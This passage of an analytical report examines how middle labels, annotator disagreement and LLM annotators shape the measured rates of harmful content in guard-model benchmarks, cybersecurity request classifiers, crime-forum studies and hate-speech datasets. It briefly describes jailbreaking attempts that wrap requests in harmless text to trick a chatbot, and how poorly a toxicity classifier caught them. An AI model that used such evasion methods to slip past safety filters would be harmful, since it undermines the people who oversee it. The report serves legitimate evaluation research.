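
Most public test sets for guard models have only two labels, so the team had to convert its three labels into two to calculate a score. It did this twice, counting the middle label once as safe and once as unsafe. The scores below are F1 scores for the largest model, Qwen3Guard-8B, on English prompts. F1 combines precision and recall into one number (twice their product divided by their sum), shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

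| Test set | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

The model's own labels are the same in both columns. It does far better on OpenAI's set if controversial prompts count as safe, and far better on Aegis if they count as unsafe.

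F1 equals 2 × TP / (F + H), where TP is the number of harmful items the model flags, F is the total number of items it flags, and H is the number of items that are harmful according to the reference labels. Suppose there are *c* controversial items and a share *p* of them are harmful according to the reference. Counting them as unsafe instead of safe adds 2*pc* to the numerator and *c* to the denominator, so the new score is a weighted average of the old score and 2*p*.

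On Aegis the score rose from 0.760 to 0.914. A weighted average can't exceed both of its components, so 2*p* must be greater than 0.914, and at least 46% of the controversial prompts have a harmful reference label. On OpenAI's set the score fell from 0.813 to 0.688, so 2*p* must be less than 0.688, and at most 34% of that set's controversial prompts have a harmful reference label. These are limits, so the real shares could be much further apart.

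The Qwen team's explanation is that Aegis's annotators followed a stricter policy than those who labelled OpenAI's set. The labels don't show either policy. Annotators with only two labels still have to decide every borderline item, but users of the test set see only "safe" or "unsafe" and can't tell which items were close calls.

The difference could also arise because the two sets contain different texts, and the controversial prompts in Aegis may be worse. Ruling that out would require labeling the same texts under both policies. But at least part of the difference comes from policy, since evaluations on Aegis count "Needs Caution" items as unsafe, according to Zheng and colleagues. If the Qwen team scored Aegis the same way, a model that flags borderline prompts would gain points there because of the scoring rule.

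NVIDIA's twin models show the same reversal. On OpenAI's set, the Permissive version has an F1 of 0.77 and the Defensive version 0.68, while on Aegis the Defensive version leads by 0.85 to 0.76. Ghosh and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, whatever the threshold for calling a text harmful. On Aegis it is 0.941 for both versions, and on OpenAI's set it is 0.847 for the Permissive version and 0.844 for the Defensive one. The two versions therefore rank texts about equally well but use different thresholds, and the threshold that gives the higher F1 differs between the test sets. *WildGuard* (2024), the report on a competing guard model, compared the same two versions and also found the Permissive one ahead on OpenAI's set (74.7 to 67.5) and the Defensive one ahead on Aegis, though only by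 84.8 to 82.9.

*CourtGuard* (2026) examines conflicts between WildGuard's labels and the verdicts of a system that rates each case only as safe or unsafe. Some conflicts involve dual-use requests or others at the edge of a policy, where WildGuard's categories and thresholds differ from those of OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons. Others arise because WildGuard separately labels the prompt, the response and whether the chatbot refused, and these labels don't always fit into one verdict. *WildGuard* also warns that other models may score lower on its test because their developers define harm differently.

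The choice of conversion also affects published scores. Qwen3Guard-8B's published average on seven English prompt tests is 90.0, the highest of any model in the comparison, but the team used the better of the two conversions for each test. The average would be 86.2 if controversial always counted as unsafe and 86.3 if it always counted as safe. Both are below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competitor with only two labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* discloses the practice, and it's a fair way to show that the model can adapt to different policies. But someone estimating the rate of misuse in unlabelled traffic has to pick a conversion without any scores to compare.

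A model with only two labels still has to sort borderline prompts one way or the other, and its users can't change how it does so. The team also trained a version of its medium-sized model without the controversial label, and its scores fell between those the three-label version got with the two conversions. On OpenAI's set it scored 70.2, compared with 67.9 and 80.2 for the three-label version. On Aegis it scored 86.1, compared with 90.9 and 75.3.

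The effect of the conversion also depends on whether the text comes from the user or the chatbot. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the two conversions differ by up to 15.4 points on prompts, but by no more than 6.3 points on English responses. The team suspects that this is because some test designers let borderline prompts through, trusting the chatbot to answer safely, while others want to stop a risky prompt before the chatbot sees it.

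The gap can be much wider in some languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the model scores 92.1 in English when controversial counts as unsafe and 74.8 when it counts as safe. In Arabic, the scores are 88.4 and 43.5. A company that decided to count controversial as safe after looking only at English results could miss much of what the test's annotators considered harmful in Arabic, and might then report unusually low misuse among Arabic-speaking users.

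### When the label decides what to block

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four classes, and the middle two are high-risk and low-risk dual use. The order of the classes reflects how much an activity would help attackers compared with defenders, not how likely a particular user is to be an attacker.

Even the prohibited class covers some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques in it, such as evading antivirus software, but blocks those requests anyway because the potential harm is so high. It also intends to block high-risk dual use until it has better ways to limit access to only those people it knows to be legitimate.

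A deliberate safety margin comes below that. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk requests but still blocks a large fraction of them, along with some benign ones, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A count of blocked requests is therefore very different from a count of misuse. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cybersecurity requests, 50 are prohibited, 450 are high-risk, 1,500 are low-risk and 8,000 are benign. The classifiers block everything in the top two classes, 40% of the low-risk requests and 2% of the benign ones, for a total of 1,260 requests, or 12.6%. If attackers sent 80 of the requests, the rate of misuse is 0.8%. If the company then widens the margin and blocks 60% of the low-risk requests and 4% of the benign ones, the blocked share rises to 17.2%, although there are no more attackers than before.

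The boundary between the two middle classes can also move over time. Searching for software vulnerabilities is high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find them, and low-risk if other models or tools already can. As competing models improve, the same request moves from the high-risk class to the low-risk one, so the number of high-risk requests could fall over several years even if users kept asking for the same things.

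The count also leaves out scams without malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets and game cheating, because these classifiers don't cover them. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics. Game cheats are grey on Nulled but aren't in any of the four classes here, so it would make no sense to add up or compare the middle classes of the two schemes.

### More categories, fewer ambiguous posts

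Changing the set of labels can have an even larger effect than changing how the middle label is treated. De-Marcos, Ferrer Oliva and Ruiz-Zambrano (2026), in *LLM-guided classification and extension of the MISP taxonomy*, studied 2,055 posts from three question-and-answer forums on the dark web. They started with a list of categories from MISP, a platform where security teams share threat information, and had the LLM Mistral 7B assign each post a topic and a motivation. The topic was ambiguous for 40.34% of posts, about 829 of them. By coincidence, this is almost exactly the share of grey posts on Nulled.

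The researchers then ran a clustering algorithm, which groups similar texts, on the ambiguous posts. Some groups had obvious themes, such as mental health, or confessions and personal secrets. The researchers added seven topics and one motivation to the list and had the posts classified again. The share of posts with an ambiguous topic fell to 2.95%, about 61 posts, and the share with an ambiguous motivation fell from 10.37% to 1.51%.

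The posts were the same in both rounds. A post about depression isn't hard to understand, but a list designed for cyber threats had no category for it. A missing category is a sixth reason for an item to get a middle label. It is easy to overlook because "40% of posts are ambiguous" sounds like a finding about the people who wrote them.

The drop doesn't prove that the new labels are correct. A model with more categories also has more places to put a post it can't classify reliably, and a list with no ambiguous label would bring the figure down to zero. To find out whether the second round was better, one would have to check its labels against human ones.

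New topic labels would only partly help with a grey class like Nulled's. With separate labels for account trading and game cheats, readers could decide which to count as harmful, and many would probably leave out the cheats. But a topic label couldn't show where the 40 game accounts came from.

Some ambiguity is harder to remove for a similar reason. Medina-Merodio, Ferrer-Oliva and colleagues (2026), in *Extending MISP Taxonomies for Drug-Related Forum Classification on the Dark Web*, sorted 2,904 posts by the physical form of the drug, such as powder, pills or liquid. After people reviewed the unclear posts and the researchers extended the list of forms, the unclear share fell from 23.52% to 11.29%. Many of the roughly 328 posts still unclear probably don't mention the drug's form, so more categories wouldn't help with those.

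The result also depends on what the annotator has to identify. *Extending Taxonomies and Mapping P2P Credit Card Fraud (Carding) Forums* (2026) used an LLM to label 3,260 posts about payment card fraud by four attributes: the activity, the writer's role, the product or service, and the technique. The model could identify at least one of the four in 98.71% of posts. The activity was usually explicit, but the technique often remained ambiguous. For example, a post can clearly offer card numbers for sale without mentioning how the seller got them, which leaves the technique unclear.

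## Does research on human disagreement in content moderation apply to forum posts and chatbot conversations?

Most of what researchers know about how people label borderline text comes from content moderation, the work of deciding which posts break a platform's rules. Nearly all of that research concerns hate speech and "toxic" (rude or hostile) comments, and only some of its findings hold for crime forums and chatbot conversations.

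### Hate speech, offensive language or neither

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues used an early three-level scheme in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). Crowd workers sorted about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive but not hateful language, and neither. At least three people labelled each tweet, and the majority decided its label.

| Label | Share by majority vote | Share by unanimous vote | Unanimous, as a share of the majority figure |
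|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% | 26% |
| Offensive | 76% | 53% | 70% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% | 71% |

The share of hate speech is almost four times as high under one voting rule as under the other. The last column shows that the coders' votes were usually unanimous when the majority called a tweet offensive or harmless, but usually split when the majority called it hate speech.

The crowd-work platform's headline agreement score of 92% obscures this disagreement, and the paper doesn't explain how the platform calculated it. The coders were unanimous on only 66% of tweets. With three coders per tweet, a split vote leaves at most one agreeing pair out of three, so ordinary pairwise agreement can't have been higher than about 77%.

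Davidson and colleagues then trained a simple statistical classifier on the majority labels. It recognized 61% of the hate speech and gave the rest a milder label. It also wrongly labelled about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the harmless ones as hate speech. They describe the model as biased towards milder labels, which is true of its error rates, but it still overcounts hate speech. In 1,000 tweets with the proportions above, 50 are hate speech and 760 are offensive. The classifier misses about 20 of the 50 but adds 38 offensive tweets and 3 harmless ones, so it labels about 71 tweets as hate speech.

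Dividing recall by precision gives nearly the same answer more quickly, because the correctly flagged items cancel out. Here 0.61/0.44 is 1.39, so the classifier labels about 39% more items as hate speech than the coders did.

Some of the coders' labels look careless. For example, they marked a complaint about the name of the Washington Redskins as hate speech. Other labels were consistent but debatable. Coders tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive. More votes per tweet would help with the careless labels but not with the sexist tweets, because most coders shared that judgement.

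### Carelessness and considered opinion

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. Their largest dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million comments, each judged toxic or not toxic by 4 to 10 people. It also includes about 100,000 repeat judgements, in which someone judged the same comment again.

They define a person's primary label as the one that person would choose most often over many attempts. If people depart from it with probability *p*, two answers from the same person will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). On comments that 55–60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *p* about 17.6%. The corrected toxic share is then (observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*). A vote of six to four becomes roughly 65% to 35%, so most people who gave the minority answer had it as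 their primary label.

Gordon and colleagues next imagined a classifier that always gives the majority's label. It would score perfectly against the usual reference labels, but its precision is only 0.774 and its recall 0.494 when measured against the corrected opinions of individual people. More than half of the corrected "toxic" judgements therefore concern comments that the majority labelled non-toxic.

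Recall divided by precision is 0.64, so a majority vote would report a toxic share 36% lower than the share of individual judgements that were "toxic". The gap depends on how much disagreement one attributes to carelessness. It is 42% with no correction for carelessness, and 23% when slips are estimated from patterns across annotators instead of from repeat judgements.

The correction also lowered a real classifier's ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, from 0.973 to 0.726. It made little difference on tasks with a fairly clear answer. A classifier that always sided with the majority still scored 91.1% on recognizing objects in photos and 99.7% on distinguishing the meanings of a word, but only 62.6% on judging the credibility of climate articles.

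The correction is rough. Gordon and colleagues tested it on comments that the same person had judged at least three times, so that person's usual answer was known. It closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy between the raw labels and those usual answers.

Experts also disagree about labels. *Jury Learning* (2022) cites a misinformation task in which three professional fact-checkers were unanimous on only half of the web addresses. The paper proposes predicting each annotator's label separately so that developers can choose whose votes count.

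### Experts and the public on chatbot answers

To study disagreement about chatbot safety, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations. Each person answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, political content and other policy violations. One "yes" was enough to make that person's overall rating "unsafe". The researchers later dropped 19 raters, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 36,400 overall ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

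In-house safety experts also rated every conversation, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations only the experts said "unsafe", and in 4% only the crowd did, so switching from the crowd's labels to the experts' would raise the unsafe share by 26 percentage points.

The raters also differed by background, though it's hard to say how. Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did by a standard reliability statistic, but white raters agreed most when agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues add that some demographic characteristics matter more than others, and that they can't yet separate sincere differences of opinion from careless rating or badly designed questions.

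### Should a minority vote count?

Some researchers treat the disagreement in such figures as noise that a majority vote should remove, while others think it carries information that a vote destroys. The argument usually concerns single decisions, such as whether to delete a comment, and it changes when the goal is to estimate a rate.

Annotators' mistakes can inflate the estimated rate of harmful posts. Suppose that 10% of posts are harmful under a clear codebook, and that each annotator labels 85% of harmful posts and 85% of harmless posts correctly, with independent mistakes. One annotator would report a rate of 22%, because the harmless posts wrongly labelled harmful would outnumber the harmful posts missed. Averaging the labels of a hundred such annotators would still give 22%, because it keeps every annotator's false positives. A majority vote among three would lower the figure to 14.9%,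 and a vote among five to 12.1%.

But a vote also removes opinions that aren't mistakes. In a different set of 1,000 posts, 40% of careful readers might object to 100 posts and nobody to the other 900. If a large panel votes on each post, the harmful share is 0%, even though 4% of all judgements were "harmful". If 60% of readers objected to those 100 posts, the vote would give 10% and the average 6%. The vote exaggerates the majority opinion on each post. These distortions could cancel out over many posts, but in the Jigsaw data they didn't, because the majority judged most contested comments harmless.

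Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point to an especially serious case of this loss, in which a statement offends the group it targets but few annotators belong to that group. Those few would lose nearly every vote, however consistent they were.

A moderator has to delete a post or leave it up, which overrules anyone who disagrees. A researcher estimating a rate can instead report how the annotators' votes split. The split is more informative than the winning label when the codebook leaves a post's label open, provided that the annotators resemble the people whose opinions are supposed to matter. When the codebook settles the label, a vote followed by expert review is better, because disagreement is then mostly error.

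Crime raises a further difficulty, because the researcher may want to measure actual crime rather than readers' opinions. If four in ten readers suspect that the seller of 40 game accounts stole them, that doesn't mean 40% of such sellers are thieves. And if a grey label is available, all ten readers might choose it, agreeing perfectly about a post whose legality nobody knows. Low disagreement therefore doesn't mean that a post is unambiguous.

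### Agreement about crime on forums

Annotators of crime forum posts usually have to judge legality, and a codebook can turn much of that judgement into rules. Di Tizio, Atondo Siu and colleagues (2023) used such a codebook for Hack Forums, a large English-language forum, in *A Graph-based Stratified Sampling Methodology for the Analysis of (Underground) Forums*. The codebook has a "not criminal" label and six types of crime, including malware, spam and trading credentials. Trading credentials includes selling game and social network accounts, unless the seller owns the service.

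The advertisement for 40 game accounts would therefore count as criminal on Hack Forums and grey on Nulled. Even if coders applied each rule with perfect agreement, the two forums' crime rates wouldn't be comparable.

The coders agreed fairly well. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was between 0.68 and 0.79 for three researchers. However, those figures are based on just 34, 39 and 90 newly labelled posts, and two of the three researchers had already worked on the earlier sample. Two researchers reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 on 432 posts and 0.75 on another 500, which is more convincing because the sets are larger.

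Agreement about offence is often much lower. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects results including an alpha of 0.5 for toxic comments on Wikipedia, an alpha of 0.38 for hate speech among researchers who knew the definition, and a kappa of 0.25 for toxic tweets. This lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean that crime is easier to recognize than offence.

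In *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), four researchers labelled 720 messages to the chatbot Vicuna as toxic or not. They agreed on 96.11% of the messages and judged 7.22% toxic. If 96.11% is the average agreement between pairs, chance agreement would be about 86.6% and kappa about 0.71. That kappa is close to the forum results, although the labels here are for toxicity. Small teams that write their own rules may agree more than crowd workers do.

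The Hack Forums scheme has no grey class, so none of this measures agreement on one. Its "not criminal" label includes some clear crimes, because the researchers used it for types of crime that had too few examples.

The same study shows that two classifiers can disagree about many individual posts and still produce similar totals. Di Tizio and colleagues trained two classifiers on samples of 1,500 posts that differed by 34, then ran both on about 11 million posts. Of the posts that either classifier labelled "access to system" (breaking into computers or accounts), they agreed on about two-thirds. Their totals were 146,054 and 152,126, a difference of 4%, because most of the disagreements cancelled out.

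Both totals are probably far too low. On the test posts, the first classifier had a recall of 0.24 and a precision of 0.54 for this class, so it assigns the class to fewer than half as many posts as the human coders would. The second classifier performed about as badly. Two annotators can disagree on a third of the items and still produce the same rate, and that rate can be wrong.

### When the evidence of intent lies elsewhere

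Readers can usually see an insult in the comment itself, but they often can't tell from the text whether someone has a harmful purpose. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of chatbot requests designed around this difference. Each neutral request comes with two possible motives. For example, "What methods are commonly used to prevent network intrusions?" could come from an IT specialist protecting an employer or from someone planning to break into company networks.

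Six annotators labelled each pair of request and motive as benign, ambiguous or malicious. The codebook defines a request as ambiguous if it could reasonably be read as either benign or malicious. The researchers kept a request only if, for both of its motives, at least five annotators agreed on the intended label. This reduced the set from 280 requests to 45. The other 235 were not necessarily ambiguous, because an unclear result for one motive was enough to exclude a request.

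In those 45, the wording stayed the same but the correct label changed with the motive, which real users seldom state. In the disputes over hate speech, by contrast, annotators see the same evidence and judge it differently.

The codebook also shows how easily people and an LLM can end up doing different tasks. Their instructions differ, although the paper describes them as the same. Human annotators are asked to consider the likely intent and potential consequences of a request, even one that looks innocent, while GPT-4o is told not to assume any intent beyond what the text states. On a borderline request, the human instructions favour "malicious" and the GPT-4o prompt favours "ambiguous".

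*Automatically identifying the function and intent of posts in underground forums* (Caines, Pastrana and colleagues, 2018) presents a scheme for labelling a post's type, its author's intent and its addressee. Coders reached substantial agreement on type and addressee (conventionally, a kappa above 0.6) but only fair agreement on intent (0.2 to 0.4). The study's intent labels mean something different from intent in this report, so the result is not direct evidence on it.

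The "intent" labels mostly describe the writer's attitude. They include positive, neutral, negative and gratitude, and Caines and colleagues give "I hate product not gonna use it" as an example of a negative post. The result shows that people struggle to agree on a writer's tone, but it doesn't measure how well they recognize a criminal purpose.

A broad middle label such as "neutral" can absorb content that a model fails to recognize. In a published test on 4,004 posts, an automatic model labelled 71% neutral, compared with 46% in the reference labels, and 1% negative, compared with 11.5%.

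Sometimes the missing evidence is in the surrounding thread. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, studied communities on 4chan and Reddit that produce fake sexual images of real people. A post about training an image model might come from someone teaching others or from someone who needs help. On 4chan, the researchers could usually tell which from the short chain of replies. Reddit posts were longer and covered many more topics, and a classifier trained on 4chan worked poorly on them. For Reddit, they gave up on labelling roles and actions and counted mentions of commercial apps instead.

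Their results on 4chan show how much labelling depends on visible cues. Automatic labels for the resources that a post mentions, such as tools and links, had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.68 for labels of what the writer was doing, such as sharing, requesting or discussing. Before discussing their differences, two human coders had an agreement score of 0.71 on the whole scheme, using a strict formula that counts partly matching sets of labels as disagreement.

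Chatbot conversations also need to be judged as a whole, because a harmless opening question may lead to a harmful request ten messages later. ToxicChat can't show how much people disagree about whole conversations, because Lin and colleagues labelled only the first message of each one. The DICES raters saw the earlier messages, but they judged the chatbot's reply, not the user's purpose.

Writers may also hide their purpose deliberately, as Hoheisel and colleagues suspect many did on Nulled. Someone who insults a person, by contrast, usually wants the insult to be understood. If all the annotators call a disguised post harmless, the disguise may have worked, and adding more annotators of the same kind won't help.

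Lin and colleagues found a chatbot version of this, in which users wrap a request in harmless-looking text to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. These "jailbreaking" attempts made up 1.75% of messages. A model trained on the Jigsaw comments caught 19% of all toxic messages but only 4.7% of the jailbreaking attempts.

### Samples full of suspicious items

Most of these datasets contain far more suspicious material than ordinary traffic. Davidson and colleagues chose tweets containing terms from a list of hate speech, so their 5% isn't the share of hate speech on Twitter. The DICES conversations come from people instructed to provoke the chatbot. Medeiros and colleagues favoured posts that mentioned tools or other resources when they chose 400 posts to label by hand.

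Selecting posts this way is sensible when the aim is to study rare content or train a classifier. But the share of posts in each class then reflects how the sample was selected. The selection also affects the levels of agreement, because people agree easily on the dull posts that such a sample leaves out.

Even a mild change in how posts are selected can change the share that concerns crime. In the random sample that Di Tizio and colleagues took from an earlier study, 30.6% of posts concerned crime. When they drew about equally from very active and less active members, the figure rose to 34.5%. Neither figure is the rate for Hack Forums as a whole, because both samples come only from the roughly 11 million posts, out of 42 million, that a classifier had marked as offers, requests, exchanges or tutorials.

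ToxicChat comes closer to ordinary use because it began with a random sample of messages to a public chatbot. But its 7.1% toxicity rate comes from a free demonstration site in spring 2023, and Lin and colleagues warn that users of ChatGPT and other large services may behave differently. Error rates also change with the mix of content, even if the annotator stays the same.

### What can be borrowed

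People also seem to disagree most about borderline content in these settings. Coders of Twitter posts mostly agreed about what was merely offensive but disagreed about what was hateful. Coders of forum posts disagreed more about tone and purpose than about topic or tools. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports only moderate human agreement on a dataset of mainly implicitly toxic statements.

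However, people and classifiers don't necessarily find the same posts ambiguous. Di Tizio and colleagues had two people label 500 posts on which their classifiers disagreed, and kappa was 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.75 on random posts. Part of the rise comes from lower chance agreement. With five equally common classes, a kappa of 0.80 means about 84% raw agreement, while with the class shares of the random sample, 0.75 means about 87%. People therefore found the two sets about equally hard, which is a reason for concern about building a middle class from conflicts between models, as the Qwen team did.

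The effect of voting also applies to forum posts and chatbot conversations, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject. Discussion has the same effect. ToxicChat, the Hack Forums study and the 4chan study all resolved disagreements and used a single answer, while *Let Them Down Easy!* dropped the contested requests. Researchers who want to measure the size of a grey class should therefore publish the labels from before the discussion.

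Specific error rates, however, shouldn't be carried over from one kind of content to another. Lin and colleagues tested several existing tools and models they had trained on different datasets on their chatbot messages. The last column is recall divided by precision, and shows how many messages each tool or model would flag for every 100 that the human annotators considered toxic.

| Tool or training data | Precision | Recall | Messages reported per 100 toxic ones |
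|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3% | 11.7% | 14 |
| Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer | 90.9% | 2.7% | 3 |
| HateBERT, a model for abusive language | 6.3% | 77.3% | about 1,230 |
| Model trained on Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 33 |
| Model trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 91 |

On the same messages, the estimated rate of toxicity could be a thirtieth of the human figure or twelve times as high, depending on the tool. The model trained on the right kind of text comes within 9% of the human figure, even though it misses almost a third of the toxic messages, because its false alarms offset most of these misses. These tools date from 2023, and newer ones do much better. Qwen3Guard-8B reached an F1 of 82.8 on ToxicChat with the more favourable treatment of its middle label, compared with 20.6 for OpenAI's tool in this test. But even a good tool's error rates on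 one kind of text don't establish its error rates on another.

Explanations based on who the annotators are need the most caution. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that groups with a history of being harassed, such as LGBTQ+ people and young adults, were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. People who have been harassed may recognize harassment sooner, but that gives no reason to expect young adults to be stricter about forum posts on gift card shops.

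Even within moderation, such patterns can reverse. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes an earlier study in which amateurs were more likely than experts to label a text toxic. In DICES, experts said "unsafe" far more often than non-experts. The texts and rules differed, so both results may be right, but experts clearly aren't always stricter.

On a crime forum, other differences between annotators could matter more, such as whether they know the slang, which country's law they have in mind and whether they have investigated fraud. The forum studies have only two or three coders each, too few to test this. A useful experiment would give the same few hundred posts to groups of police investigators, security professionals and ordinary forum users, with one codebook and a grey label, and keep each person's answers.

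## Where do LLM annotators go wrong on borderline text?

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares how people and LLMs label the same texts using the same codebooks, though the texts come from political science and have nothing to do with cybercrime. The researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning, and drew 100 random texts per study. Thirteen LLMs, from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026), labelled the texts, as did the three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science. The researchers didn't discuss hard cases with one another, because the models wouldn't have had access to anything they agreed on.

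Agreement among the three human annotators varied widely between tasks. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning and −0.02, no better than chance, for emotive rhetoric. In the seven tasks where they agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, their alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

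The researchers then looked at individual texts. They set aside one of the three coders, called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, and checked how often the models matched the coder they had set aside.

| | Tasks with higher human agreement | Tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model matches the third coder, clear texts | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Model matches the third coder, ambiguous texts | 0.66 | 0.65 |
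| Disagreement between models, all three coders agree | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement between models, coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The first two rows show raw agreement. With three human coders and two labels, every disagreement is a two-to-one split, so 0.66 is how often a model chose the majority's label when the coders disagreed. A coder picked at random from the three would match that majority two-thirds of the time, so by this measure the models were about as good as a person at labeling such texts.

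The last two rows use Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models answering "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. Two dissenters out of 13 give 0.26, so an average of 0.250 could come from roughly two dissenters on every text or from a mixture of even splits and unanimous votes. In both cases, the models voted lopsidedly on many texts that divided the people.

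Clearer instructions removed much of the disagreement. For one task, about an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a new codebook with sharper definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance for mixed cases. Human alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Practice may explain part of that gain, because the same people labelled the same texts twice. But practice can't explain why most of the recent models also improved, with several reaching 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

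Each of 165 American crowd workers labelled 20 texts from one task, half on which the models agreed most and half on which they agreed least. The workers also disagreed more on the texts with the least model agreement, where the Gini impurity of their labels was 14 points higher. They consistently agreed with the three coders less than the models did.

The researchers conclude that there is little reason to prefer attentive human coders to LLMs on quality alone. Their evidence does not establish this for a benign–grey–crime scheme, because their labels were binary and mostly political. Their coders also had no training or trial round, so a trained team might have outperformed the models. The researchers wrote most of the codebooks from short descriptions in the articles, although the main findings held for three studies whose original codebooks were more detailed.

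Like the 83% accuracy on Nulled, agreement figures don't show the direction of the errors. When a model differs from the majority on 34 of 100 ambiguous texts, the measured rate on those texts could stay the same if the errors cancel out, or shift by as much as 34 points if they all go the same way.

### The same comparison on harmful content

People and LLMs also disagree about harmful content, and sometimes the people are the ones who misread the codebook. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tested very long definitions, called constitutions. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. Three people and three LLMs (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used the same constitutions to judge 392 conversations from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing chatbots.

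The gap was widest for non-violent crime, the category closest to the Nulled labels. The people disagreed among themselves on 30% of conversations, and the models on 8%. For harassment the figures were 4.3% and 3.8%, and for hate speech 2.3% and 1.4%.

Across the three categories, the human majority and the model majority disagreed about intent in 91 cases. Berlin and Swanda examined all of them and found two recurring human mistakes. Human annotators filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, but didn't also mark it as crime. They also flagged content that looked shocking, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the rules.

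The first mistake is partly due to the set-up, because the models judged one category at a time and could not choose a neighbouring one instead. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco's AI Defense unit, were also testing their own method against definitions they had written with the help of AI. Their result is good evidence that models follow long rules consistently, but weaker evidence that the rules draw the line in the right place.

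LLMs also agreed with one another more than people did when labelling posts about the 2024 US election. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), six LLMs labelled nearly 98,000 posts from X, and crowd workers labelled 1,000 of them, with three workers per post. The table gives Cohen's kappa for three of the five labels.

| Label | Between LLMs | Between people | One LLM against the human majority |
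|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.28–0.46 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.26–0.37 |

For speculation, the models' labels matched one another far better than they matched the people's. Even so, the models applied the label to anywhere from 32.8% to 58.6% of the same posts.

Judged against the human workers' labels, the LLM annotators probably labelled posts as speculation too often. A majority vote of several models caught about 85% of the posts that the human majority called speculation, but kappa between the two votes was only about 0.31. Kappa could be that low only if the models also labelled many other posts as speculation. If the human majority used the label for 20% to 50% of posts, the models' false positive rate must have been roughly 40% to 55%. Some of these false positives are posts that one worker in three had labelled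 as speculation, so not all of them are clear errors.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) traced false positives to particular topics. They asked whether each of 25,974 comments about immigration from the TikTok accounts of German political parties was hostile to immigrants or only critical of immigration policy. One version of the prompt posed this as a single question. In the other, the model first decided whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed those groups negatively.

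| Model and prompt | Share labelled hostile |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.2, single question | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, with reasoning | 30.6% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, without reasoning | 32.0% |

Crowd workers labelled 21.7% of 1,200 test comments hostile, which is almost the same as the rate in the first row, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the test comments came from a sample that deliberately included more suspicious material. GPT-5.2 had flagged about 40% of that sample using the single question, compared with 30.2% of all the comments, and people confirmed only 49% of those flags. If the same proportions hold for the test comments, reweighting them to match the full set gives a human rate of about 17%, so even the best set-up would be four or five points too high.

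With the single question, GPT-5.2 labelled comments on welfare and economic competition as hostile 28.7 points more often than people did, but with two questions the gap was 0.7 points. For comments on border control, all four set-ups exceeded the human rate by 45 to 63 points. Hakimi and colleagues found that this overlabelling had a negligible effect on overall performance. But it would badly mislead anyone who compared topics, because people who comment on border control would seem far more hostile than they are.

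### Some models flag too much and others too little

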